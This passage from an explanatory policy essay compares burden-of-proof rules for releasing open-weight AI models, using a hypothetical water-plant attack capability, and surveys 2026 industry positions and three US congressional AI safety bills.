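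The tiers also need thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that the industry has no common standard. They think formal international standards would take too long, so they want government AI safety institutes to develop thresholds and tests in the meantime. For each degree of openness, a developer would then have to show that its model meets a defined standard, perhaps by submitting a "safety case", a structured argument supported by evidence.

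Dries Buytaert starts from the opposite default. He would let developers publish a model unless the government has clear evidence that releasing it would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with closed models and other available tools. The government would also need clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger, rather than move access to another country or website.

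Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or comparable damage to society, not ordinary fraud or product failures. He would also block a release only if safeguards in products and rules about their use couldn't prevent the danger in time. When he wrote his July 2026 essay on dri.es, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached this threshold, but he believed one eventually would.

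Buytaert would still regulate other releases. He once wanted software to go through something like drug approval, but now prefers the way governments regulate cars, with safety standards for manufacturers and separate tests for drivers. Under his scheme, model developers would be responsible for testing, websites for the integrity of the files they distribute, product builders for what a model can access, and users for deliberate misuse.

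### One tool under two rules

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that can take over the control systems of a simulated water plant in 3 of 20 attempts, while the best existing open model never succeeds. Nobody knows whether the new model would work against a real plant, where staff could intervene. A foreign developer may be about to publish a similar model, but nobody outside that company knows.

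Under Buytaert's test, the government asks whether release would make a catastrophe much easier and whether blocking release would help. The simulation suggests that release might make a catastrophe much easier, but three successes are not clear evidence that attackers could poison a city. Whether blocking would help depends on the foreign developer's plans. Both answers are unknown, so the test permits release. A rule that restricts release whenever an answer is unknown would keep the weights private.

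Better evidence could remove the disagreement. If engineers showed that the attack worked on real equipment, and the foreign developer turned out to have nothing similar, both rules would block the release. If the attack always failed on real equipment, both would allow it.

| Would release make catastrophe much easier? | Would blocking it help? | Buytaert's test | Restrict when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
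| Yes | Yes | Block | Block |
| Yes | Unknown | Publish | Block |
| Unknown | Yes | Publish | Block |
| Unknown | Unknown | Publish | Block |
| No | Any answer | Publish | Publish |
| Any answer | No | Publish | Publish |

The rules differ only in who has the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive. That is the government under Buytaert's rule and the developer under the other.

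Either default can lead to large losses. In the AI example, restriction was better once the chance of danger exceeded about 17%. If the chance is only 10%, release is worth 13 and restriction is worth 9, so restricting because the answer is unknown leaves society 4 worse off. If testers never find the answer, the limit never ends and the loss is 13. But if the chance of danger is 50%, release is worth −15 and restriction is worth 5. Few officials would call a 50% chance clear evidence, so under Buytaert's test they would probably allow the release, leaving society 20 worse off than under restriction.

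The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people gather. The developer has the model and is usually best placed to test it. If the government has to prove danger, thorough testing by the developer may only help officials block its product. If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to test but also a reason to choose easy tests, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford the testing.

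Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. A law could make every developer of a sufficiently capable model submit to independent tests, while still requiring officials to justify blocking a release. In the water-plant case, officials would get tests on real equipment without first having to decide whether unclear results should block the release.

A deadline could divide the burden of proof further. The developer might have to wait three months while testers examine the model, and could then release it unless officials had shown a serious danger. That would limit the harm from a needless restriction, but a model whose danger took four months to discover would already be public.

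### The positions in 2026

The companies in the 2026 dispute disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. The dispute began with reports in July that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft led the response, an open letter dated 24 July and titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signers argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can break into or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail.

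Many of the signers have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. OpenAI mostly sells hosted access, so its signature is more surprising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the day before the letter's date that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

As described earlier, Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models and wanted mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei also supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments, and action against industrial-scale distillation. In his statement for Anthropic, he reasoned that banning American businesses from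 using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights expand access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried especially about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years to deliver. He thought safety testing would be effective only if it were global and included China.

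A rule that requires testing must also specify what happens after the results come in. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block models that fail an independent audit. According to Coin Insider, the proposal would also let the government reverse the release of those models. Reversal would work only for hosted models, however.

Anthropic's later lobbying made its position less clear. In October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. If he is right, the draft fell well short of what Amodei had called for in June.

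Campaign groups wanted more. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards written by the government, not by AI companies.

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

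| Proposal | Main sponsors | What happens before release | Who has to act if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations check models, without binding federal safety standards | The government, to block the release |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations check models, and the developer needs government approval | The developer, to win approval |
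| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies test models against federal standards | The developer, to meet the standards, and the government, to block a model it still thinks too dangerous |

The last column is an inference from how each proposal works. The MONITOR Act comes closest to restricting release when the answer is unknown, because a developer can't release a model without approval. The revised FRONTIER Act is closer to Buytaert's default. The SAFE AI Act combines the two. Maloy, the act's only Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, according to a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

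*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's original July text as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, shows how a law could make Buytaert's first question more precise. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Officials would still have to decide how likely such an incident must be before they block a release.

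That version would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The version grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. He treats state laws as insurance, since a state can still act if Congress passes a weak law or a federal agency fails.

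The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Peter Barnett's concern about losing control of development itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. They consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models keep improving at their recent pace, by then anyone could probably download a model as capable as today's best.

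The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately. But an order to halt an open-weight model would have to come before its weights were published, probably without the test results that the new evaluators would later provide.
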